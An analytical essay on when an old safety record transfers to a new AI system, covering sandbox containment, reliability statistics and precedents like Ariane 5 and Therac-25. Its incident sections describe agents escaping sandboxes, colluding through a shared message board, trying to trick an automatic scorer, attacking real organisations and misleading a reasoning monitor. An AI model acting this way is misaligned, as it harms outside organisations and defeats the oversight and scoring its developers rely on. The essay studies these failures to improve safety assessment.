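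Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2014), worked out when researchers can calculate a result for a new population from results in an old one. They draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark each variable that might behave differently in the new population. If the populations differ only in how common certain groups are, such as age groups, the old results can often be reweighted with the formula

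P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z), summed over the groups z.

The left side is the chance of outcome y in the new population if someone applies measure x. The right side takes the old result for each group and weights it by that group's share of the new population.

Suppose a model escaped its sandbox in 0.01% of runs on tasks it could solve and in 1% of runs on tasks it could not. If 5% of the old tasks were too hard for it, the overall rate was about 0.06%. If 22% of the new tasks are too hard, the expected rate is about 0.23%, nearly four times as high. But this estimate assumes that the rate for each kind of task has stayed the same. If the new model is also better at breaking out, those rates have changed, and the developer needs new evidence because reweighting the old results cannot correct for the change.

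### A procedure

These accounts differ in detail but lead to much the same procedure. An evaluator first describes, step by step, how the practice prevents harm and lists the conditions each step needs. The evaluator then checks whether each condition holds for the new system, beginning with the ones most likely to have changed. Any condition that nobody has checked counts as a gap in the argument, even if there is no sign that it has failed.

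The list will never be complete. People who don't know why a practice works, like the Mediterranean bean eaters, can't begin one and have to rely on how the practice has done in varied circumstances. Engineers can begin one for a sandbox because they know how it protects outsiders, which is by confining the effects of a model's actions to machines that staff can wipe. For that to work, at least the five conditions in the table have to hold.

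| Condition | Why it usually held for older programs | A check before testing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the outside is open without the staff's knowledge | Engineers closed the routes they knew about | Try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox |
| The program cannot find new flaws in the sandbox or in any service it can reach | Most programs followed fixed instructions | Let an equally skilled model attack a fully disconnected copy |
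| The program does not look for a way out | Only malicious programs did | Set tasks that have no permitted solution and watch what the model does |
| Separate runs cannot help one another | Most runs left nothing that later ones could use | Search shared services for anything that runs have left there |
| Staff notice an attempt in time to stop it | They could study one program at their own pace | Stage a break-out and time the response |

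### Proven-in-use arguments and Ariane 5

Engineers face the same problem when they want to reuse an old component in a new machine. They sometimes rely on a proven-in-use argument, which holds that a component is safe because it has run long enough without a dangerous failure. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, ask what must be true for such an argument to work. They start from the usual assumption that failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they are rare, independent events with a constant average rate. Software behaves roughly like this if its surroundings trigger its faults at random and the statistical pattern of triggering stays the same over time.

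They derive practical requirements from this. The component must have run in an environment typical of its intended use, including the changes that occur there. All the components in the record must be similar, and one with a repaired bug usually counts as a different component. People must be able to observe every failure and must record each one, along with all the time in use.

A component's operating conditions can change even if nobody modifies the component. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They roughly estimate that it had delivered 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger increased as they gained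 experience.

In their other example, the European launcher Ariane 5 reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, including its software. One number in the software, which depended on the rocket's horizontal movement, had no protection against becoming too large. The Ariane 4 programmers had left it unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and because they thought the number was physically limited or had a large margin. Since the unit had worked before, engineers tested it less for Ariane 5. On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated horizontally much more than Ariane 4 did, and the number became too large. The main and back-up computers both crashed, the autopilot treated their error messages as flight data, and the rocket was lost.

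Schäbe and Braband suppose that the component had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. That count runs to 2003, so the engineers in 1996 had a shorter record, but even a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have produced only the small values that the software could handle. The engineers could have found the problem by feeding Ariane 5's planned flight path into the old unit. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements. It also found that the code contained no explanation of why the number was unprotected, so a reviewer reading it would not have learned which condition to check.

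Under these requirements, a new AI model is a new component with no track record. An unchanged sandbox is still the same component, but its environment includes the model running inside it. A more capable model can therefore cause the sandbox to fail, as the new flight path did with the navigation unit.

### Drift through small changes

Comparing each system with the one just before it can go badly wrong over time, even though it seems cautious. System A may be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C.

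US law on medical devices shows how this happens. Under a 1976 law, makers of the riskiest devices generally have to show that their devices are safe and effective. Makers of most moderate-risk devices can instead show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If its technology differs, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the old device and that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The older device may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

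In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced such a chain of comparisons for the ASR XL, a hip implant that reached the market without a clinical trial. Its maker recalled it in 2010, by which time British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. Surgeons had stopped using some of its early metal-on-metal hips because they failed too often. Each comparison may have looked reasonable by itself, but no earlier device had the same combination of features as the ASR XL.

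A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the procedure could not establish safety, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the devices at the start of the chains. The Food and Drug Administration kept the procedure. It does let makers improve a simple device without repeating an expensive trial.

A sandbox can gradually become inadequate if a developer keeps accepting it because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If the length of task that models can complete grows by 30% with each new model, seven such increases make it more than six times as long. It is safer to compare each new model with the last one the sandbox was tested against.

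### How isolation failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes without internet access. Their one deliberate opening was an internal service from which models could install software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model that each work through a task without supervision) exploited previously unknown flaws in this service. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

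METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent at OpenAI investigating the agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the only account of that is the company's own.

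By that account, the sandbox had passed OpenAI's tests, but the models could find new flaws in a service the sandbox exposed. They also looked for ways out, especially when they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents in separate runs helped one another, so the 1,200 runs were far from independent. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations.

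Probably nobody could have listed the particular flaws beforehand. But the assumption that the models couldn't find such flaws was doubtful from the start, because the purpose of the evaluation was to measure how well they could.

There was also direct evidence in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the package service and evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or how significant it was. By July 8, agents had regained internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several missed warnings. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the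 incident by then, so the estimate may be too favourable to the monitoring available in July.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, in six of 141,006 runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, from January, which the first search had missed. An outside partner had built all the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they didn't need to find a flaw in the sandbox.

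Leaving a route open from a sandbox to the internet is an old kind of mistake. The easiest check in the table, trying to connect to an outside address, would probably have revealed it before the evaluation began. Anthropic lists careful validation of access paths and real-time monitoring among the precautions that would have helped. But the mistake could now do more harm. When one model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into a real company's application. Earlier programs may have run in sandboxes with similar mistakes and done nothing with the open connection. If so, sandboxes owe part of their good record to the programs people ran in them, and the isolation was weaker than it looked.

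The record was also incomplete. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anyone counting Anthropic's escapes in June 2026 would have found none, though some had already happened. Schäbe and Braband's requirement to observe and record every failure is meant to prevent this.

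Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). In September it revised this view, finding that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and were biased towards concluding that real systems were simulated. Anthropic had seen no sign of such serious misbehaviour in its checks before release. It had never tested a model in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Such a test would be close to the check in the table's third row.

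The estimated rate of attacks also depends heavily on the reference class. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as serious, so the total remained seven attacks on outsiders, or about one per 69 million transcripts. Among the runs in its first search, the rate was about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulated rates may not carry over to the real world, but they are a better guide than the other two for a developer who is about to give a similar model an impossible task and isn't certain that the connection is closed.

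Even models from the same period can behave very differently. In July, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that staff had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If a sandbox had contained one of those three models, that would be weak evidence that it could contain Mythos 5.

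### Whether AI is a normal technology

People who expect older safety practices to work for AI often assume that AI is like earlier technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they expect its effects to depend on slow human processes, as those of earlier technologies did, and because they think people can remain in control. They don't mean that AI will have little effect, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

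Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their spread through society. Methods may improve quickly, they argue, but the later stages take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in dangerous uses, because developers can't foresee all the conditions of use. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict sepsis early.

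If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be time to gather experience before AI takes over dangerous work, and regulators can adapt the methods they already use. But they also hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress in methods matters little in itself. The 2026 incidents are hardest to reconcile with this claim, because the harm came from models under test, some of which their developers never meant to release. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks does not protect outsiders from a developer's own tests.

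Other details of the incidents fit their view better. Staff left a connection open, did not pass on a warning and switched off safeguards for a test, all of which happen in other industries. Ordinary precautions also seem to work. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The case that AI differs is strongest where a model can defeat the measure meant to control it. At OpenAI, the models found new flaws and shared what they learned. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the worst of the incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor too that the environment was simulated. A faulty pump can't mislead its alarm in this way.

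AI may also be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team was uncertain and partly divided. Such acceleration wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for fast progress in methods, but it would leave less time to check a sandbox before the next model arrives.

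Narayanan and Kapoor argue on their blog, *AI Snake Oil*, that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its probability. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that people can split the event into three parts that do have precedents, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. They can estimate the chance of very capable AI from past progress, the chance that it pursues the wrong goals from the misbehaviour of existing systems, and the chance of extinction from what people and invasive species have done to other species.

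Splitting the problem into parts is good advice, and the procedure for sandboxes does this too. But each of Tokson's parts has its own reference class problem, and it is far from clear that invasive species are relevantly similar to AI. The errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of 27. This would not trouble Tokson, who argues that regulators should act on rough estimates when the possible harm is catastrophic.

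Settling whether AI as a whole is normal doesn't help much to justify a particular safety norm. Anyone who wants to rely on an old record has to name the conditions the practice needs and show that AI systems still meet them. For isolation, repeated failed attempts by skilled models to leave a sandbox of the same design would be good evidence if staff had recorded every attempt, but slow adoption of AI in the economy would be no evidence.

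Those who say that AI is different have to name a condition that AI breaks, show that the safety practice depends on it, and explain why engineers can't restore it or do without it. The OpenAI incident meets the first two requirements for sandboxes that contain a connected service, because the models found new flaws in such a service. It doesn't meet the third, because a developer could remove the service and every other connection. Much of the old record would then still apply, if someone had checked that the connections were gone.

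## Calculating what a past record is worth after a change

After showing that an old record is relevant to a new situation, we still have to calculate how much it is worth there. The calculation starts from the simplest case, in which nothing has changed. Even then, a clean record supports much weaker conclusions than most people would guess.

### A clean record under unchanged conditions

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the outcome of one use has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still fits such a record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

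(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has had *n* independent uses without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

For example, suppose a developer checks 10,000 sessions in which an AI agent worked for customers and finds no harmful action. The upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is then 3 in 10,000 sessions. If the service goes on to handle a million sessions a week, the clean record is compatible with up to 300 harmful actions a week. To bring the limit down to one a week, the developer would need three million clean sessions.

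*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how probable the different rates were before the record began.

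The rule also assumes that whoever checks the results detects every failure, and that the test cases come up as often as they would in real use. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states both assumptions.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave a more intuitive result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for *t* hours without a failure, and that is all anyone knows about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. To derive this, assume that every constant failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After *t* clean hours, the chance of another *s* clean hours is then

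*t* / (*t* + *s*).

This probability is one half when *s* = *t*, 91% when *s* is a tenth of *t*, and 10% when *s* is nine times *t*. A year without an escape is therefore decent evidence about the next month but poor evidence about the next decade, even if the developer never changes the model or the sandbox.

### How much operation it takes

For very rare failures, the rule of three requires impractical amounts of testing. Engineers commonly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid the need for this much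 testing.

They also rejected a popular shortcut, running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But confirming the independence would again take an infeasible amount of testing. The same objection applies to a developer who puts a second barrier around a sandbox and multiplies the two failure rates, because a model skilled enough to get through the first barrier is more likely than average to get through the second.

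Self-driving cars have a less extreme target, but a test fleet still can't realistically reach it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

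Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, agree that nobody can show this in practice just by operating the cars. They propose starting with a small amount of driving and using the results to justify a little more, so that predictions never extend far beyond the driving already done. This approach suits AI services quite well, since a developer can easily limit how many people use a new model. It also exposes some people to the risk before anyone has good statistical evidence that the risk is low.

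Standards for industrial equipment apply similar arithmetic. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband report that a proven-in-use argument for that level needs 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the figure the rule of three gives. At the same confidence, level 4 would need 300 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

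The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for its two highest safety levels, 3 and 4, along with at least two years' experience on different equipment and records of even minor changes. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure support an upper limit of three failures per million hours. That is 30 times too high for level 3, so the hours can only supplement other evidence. An AI service that runs 10,000 copies of a model at once would reach a million hours in just over four days. Two years' experience would be much harder to get, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

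Schäbe and Braband's estimate for the Therac-25 radiation machine shows that a record can look respectable yet contain little operating experience. They count the roughly 50,000 treatments before the first overdose as 50,000 operating hours, a sixth of the hours required for level 1. But they also assume that each machine treated 20 patients a day, so at an hour per treatment it would have run for 20 hours a day. With an eight-hour day, the same assumptions give 20,000 hours, or a fifteenth of the requirement.

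Counting treatments avoids that problem. After 50,000 clean treatments, the upper limit is about one overdose in 17,000. By early 1987 there had been six overdoses in an estimated 100,000 treatments, also about one in 17,000. The counts are rough, so the close match is a coincidence, but it shows that the clean record never ruled out the danger.

### Adding what people know beforehand

Assessors usually know something about a system before it runs, such as how carefully engineers built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the system's record. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior distribution, which the assessor updates as results come in. However, hardly anyone could defend a probability for every possible rate. When the record contains no failures, the answer also depends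 heavily on the prior, so choosing one for mathematical convenience can produce false confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, not a complete prior distribution. It then uses the past record to update every prior distribution that fits those statements, and reports the lowest confidence that results.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system fails in at most 1 of 10,000 trials, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000. The system then completes 200 trials without a failure. The distribution that gives the lowest confidence has only two possible rates:

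- With probability 80%, the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. Of all the rates that meet the assessor's expectation, this one makes a clean record least likely.
- With probability 20%, the failure rate is just over 1 in 1,000. Of all the rates that miss the target, this one makes a clean record most likely.

The chance of 200 clean trials is 98.0% in the first case and 81.9% in the second. The assessor's confidence in the target is therefore

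(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827.

Anyone who accepts the 80% must be at least 82.7% confident after the trials, whatever else they believe about the rate.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million miles, well above the 275 million from the rule of three.

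The result depends heavily on the prior confidence, so someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many proved sound after long use. They have in mind simple back-up systems that can bring a car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A sandbox is more like these back-up systems than like the model inside it, so high prior confidence is easier to defend for the sandbox than for the model. Even so, the prior confidence can't support a claim stricter than the failure rate it applies to. An assessor who is 90% sure of no more than one failure in 10,000 can never use this method to support a claim of one in 100,000, however long the system runs without a failure.

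### Moving a record to a new setting

Standards often either count an old record in full or disregard it. IEC 61508 accepts experience only with an identical system under identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests this is too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability. At the other extreme, an assessor may add the old trials to the new ones. The assessor can instead state a no-worse-than belief, which is how confident they are that the new situation is at least as safe as the old one.

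Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an example with a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The car and its software stay the same. Difficult combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14% of driving situations in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor makes three statements:

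- There is an 80% probability that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 situations in winter.
- There is an 80% probability that it does so in summer.
- There is a 90% probability that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set a target of at most 1 failure in 1,000 situations in summer. After 200 summer trials without a failure, they report a confidence of 0.844 that the system meets the target if there is no winter record, and about 0.899 if there are also 1,000 failure-free winter trials. They estimate that the 1,000 winter trials replace about 120 summer trials, so a winter trial is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one.

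The inputs printed in the paper give lower figures than these. With no winter trials, the winter record drops out of the calculation and the answer is 0.827, as above. With 1,000 winter trials, the answer can't exceed 0.847, because the following prior beliefs satisfy all three statements and give exactly 0.847. The paper omits the proof of its formula, so it is hard to tell where the difference comes from.

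| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Probability before any trials | Probability after 1,000 clean winter trials and 200 clean summer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.1% |
| 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

The table also shows why the benefit of old trials levels off. Clean winter trials are good evidence against the second row, in which the car is unsafe in both seasons, and that is where most of the gain comes from. They are no evidence at all against the third row, in which the car is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer. That row represents the assessor's doubt that summer is no worse, and only summer trials can reduce it. (The last row is hardly believable, but nothing in the three statements excludes it, and the first clean winter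 trial does.)

With still more winter trials, the guaranteed confidence goes down. On the printed inputs, it peaks at about 0.858 after about 2,200 winter trials and falls to 0.755 after 10,000, which is lower than before the car had driven. A run of 10,000 clean trials would be rather surprising if the car failed once in 10,000 winter situations, as in the first row, but would be certain in the third row. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in their model and described such a record as "too good to be true".

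The result comes from how little the assessor was willing to state beforehand, and a sensible engineer would not take it to mean that the car had become more dangerous. An assessor with good reason to think the car might be practically perfect in both seasons can add that as a fourth statement, and a long winter record would then count in its favour. Without such a reason, thousands of extra old trials add little support.

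The 90% probability is the weakest part of the example. Fewer difficult situations in summer are a reason to expect fewer failures, but no formula derives 90% from the 14% and 9% figures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that link to future work.

### When developers replace the system

They also leave changes to the system itself for future work. Putting a new model in an unchanged sandbox changes only the sandbox's setting. But a record of how an AI agent treated customers is about the agent itself, which a new model replaces.

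Zhao and colleagues had already considered this case. Suppose an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers given the 90% prior confidence. The number of further miles that a new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles the new version needs |
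|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |
| 50% | About 300 million |

(The last row applies their formula to a case they did not report.) A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version was extremely safe and can only compare the new version with it. At 50% confidence, the requirement is higher than the 275 million miles for a car with no history at all, so the old record no longer helps.

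Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that treating a new system as if it were the old one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is better. Suppose an old system is perfect with probability 90% and otherwise fails in 1 of 10 uses. The new one is also perfect with probability 90% but otherwise fails in only 1 of 1,000 uses, so it is certainly no worse. Each then passes 100 tests. The old system would almost never do that if it failed in 1 of 10 uses, so it is almost certainly perfect. The new system would usually pass even if it failed in 1 of 1,000 uses, so most of the doubt about it remains. After the tests, the new system's expected failure rate is about 300 times as high as the old one's, so an assessor who used the old system's probabilities for the new one would greatly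 underestimate its failure rate.

Littlewood and colleagues also derive what a no-worse-than belief is worth by itself. If the old system is known to fail with probability *p*, and the assessor is sure with confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the highest expected failure rate for the new system is

1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 95%, this is about 5%. The old system's excellent record hardly affects the result. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about whether the new system is worse, because a worse system could fail every time.

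### Whether a more capable model is no worse

Salako and colleagues list several grounds for a no-worse-than belief. Engineers may have built the new system with better methods, repaired known faults, or added an independent safety monitor. The old setting may have been deliberately harsher than the new one, or the new setting may contain fewer of the inputs that usually cause trouble. Each ground leaves some doubt. For example, a repair can introduce a new fault, or the engineers may have misjudged which inputs cause trouble.

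The argument is simplest for the safety monitor. If the monitor only adds a chance to stop, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so it can't fail more often.

This argument works in reverse when a developer puts a more capable model in an unchanged sandbox. If the new model can do everything the old one could and more, it can escape by any route open to the old one, and it may find others. Based on ability alone, it is natural to believe that the new setting is no better than the old one, so a developer who claims 90% confidence that it is no worse has to explain why.

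One possible explanation is that the new model tries to escape less often. The chance of an escape in a given run is the chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Anthropic's simulations suggest that the chance of trying can fall, since its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. But if a new model tries a third as often and is four times as likely to succeed when it does, escapes become a third more frequent. The developer therefore needs evidence about both how often the model tries and how often it succeeds. Evidence about how often it tries may be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

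A better explanation is that the developer has also changed the sandbox, for instance by removing a connected service. Since that only removes escape routes, the argument is similar to the one about the safety monitor and could justify high confidence. Otherwise, the 50% row in the table above applies to a developer who can't say whether the new model is more or less likely to escape, and that developer should give the old runs almost no weight.

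### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that one run has no effect on another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2024) examined what happens if the assessor has some doubt about this assumption. Their model includes both the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If the second is higher, failures come in clusters, and in the extreme case all the runs succeed or all of them fail.

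If the assessor suspects that all test runs might share one outcome, clean tests at first raise confidence in the system and eventually lower it. Suppose a good system fails on average once in 100,000 independent runs. It has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. If all runs share one outcome, a system that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of a clean record of any length. As the clean record grows, it therefore increasingly favours the explanation that the system is worse and its runs share an outcome. This could happen if all the test cases were easy in the same way, or if the software that checks for failures was broken.

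A small doubt about whether tests were independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests were independent, the limit at 99% confidence is 4.7 in 100,000. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises it to 1 in 10.

They identify two ways to avoid this loss of confidence. If the system may be free of faults, clean tests no longer lower confidence, because no explanation fits a long clean record better than a perfect system. An occasional failure can also help, because a single failure among many successes shows that the runs don't all share one outcome. A sandbox log that shows a few minor leaks, each caught and explained, may therefore be more reassuring than one that shows none.

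The log also has to contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Whether the log records the kind of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can matter a great deal after just one. In one comparison, an assessor who took account of the kind of failure needed about a thousand times more failure-free operation to regain confidence than one who knew only that a failure had happened.

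In another of their cases, no amount of clean operation was enough. The assessor's earlier beliefs had allowed that a reliable monitor might never make one of the two mistakes. When the monitor made that mistake, the most sceptical assessor had to conclude that it was unreliable. A sandbox log should likewise distinguish between, say, a model that contacted an outside website and one that reached another run's files. Salako and Muhammad also warn that their results apply only in the period between significant software updates or changes of environment, which can be a few weeks for an AI developer.

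These calculations assume that every failure in the log is real and that none is missing. If staff notice only one failure in ten, a record of *n* runs with no logged failures is worth about as much as *n*/10 such runs with perfect detection. The effect is similar if the runs fall into groups of ten that share an outcome.

Attackers cause a different problem because they learn. An attack that takes months to find may take minutes to copy, so the failure rate can jump just after a long clean period. If attackers triple the failure rate, its future upper limit is three times the limit calculated from the record. The table shows how these three changes affect the main figures in this section. The last row uses the inputs as printed in the winter and summer example.

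| Figure | As calculated | Runs share an outcome in groups of ten | Attackers triple the failure rate afterwards | Staff notice one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit per million sessions, after 10,000 clean ones | 300 | 3,000 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Chance of another clean period of the same length | 50% | 50%, but failures come ten at a time | 25% | 9% |
| Fatality-free miles needed to match human drivers | 275 million | 2.75 billion | 825 million | 2.75 billion |
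| Clean hours needed for safety integrity level 1 | 300,000 | 3 million | 900,000 | 3 million |
| Confidence after 1,000 old and 200 new clean trials | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In the last row, each change brings the confidence below the 0.80 that the assessor had before any trials. The factors of ten and three are only examples. For a sandbox, nobody knows what share of escapes staff notice, and if that share might be close to zero, a log with no recorded escapes sets no useful limit on how often they happen.

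Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had two of these problems. Staff missed the attacks when they happened, and the runs were not independent because they shared a misconfiguration. Before the company knew of any attack on an outsider in its 141,006 runs, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about one attack per 47,000 runs. Its first search found six attacks, which is twice that rate.

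## Trusting a measure because its workings are understood

We know from how computers work that a computer without network hardware can't send data over a network, so we don't need a thousand clean runs to believe it. Such reasoning can cover situations that have never occurred, so it is especially useful when the track record is short. But it can also be wrong, and people may not notice until the measure fails.

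Bridge building suggests how much good theory can add to experience. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Materials and inspections improved too, so better theory probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

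### Explaining how a measure prevents harm

A causal explanation describes the steps by which a measure prevents harm. The explanation for a sandbox holds only if the model can affect the world solely through machines that staff wipe afterwards. A single exception, such as a memory stick that someone carries to another machine, makes the explanation wrong.

People can often discover that an explanation of how a safety measure works is wrong before anyone gets hurt. If a sandboxed model reaches an outside address, the explanation of how the sandbox contains it is wrong, even if the model only downloaded a harmless file. OpenAI had such evidence in May 2026, when staff saw forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

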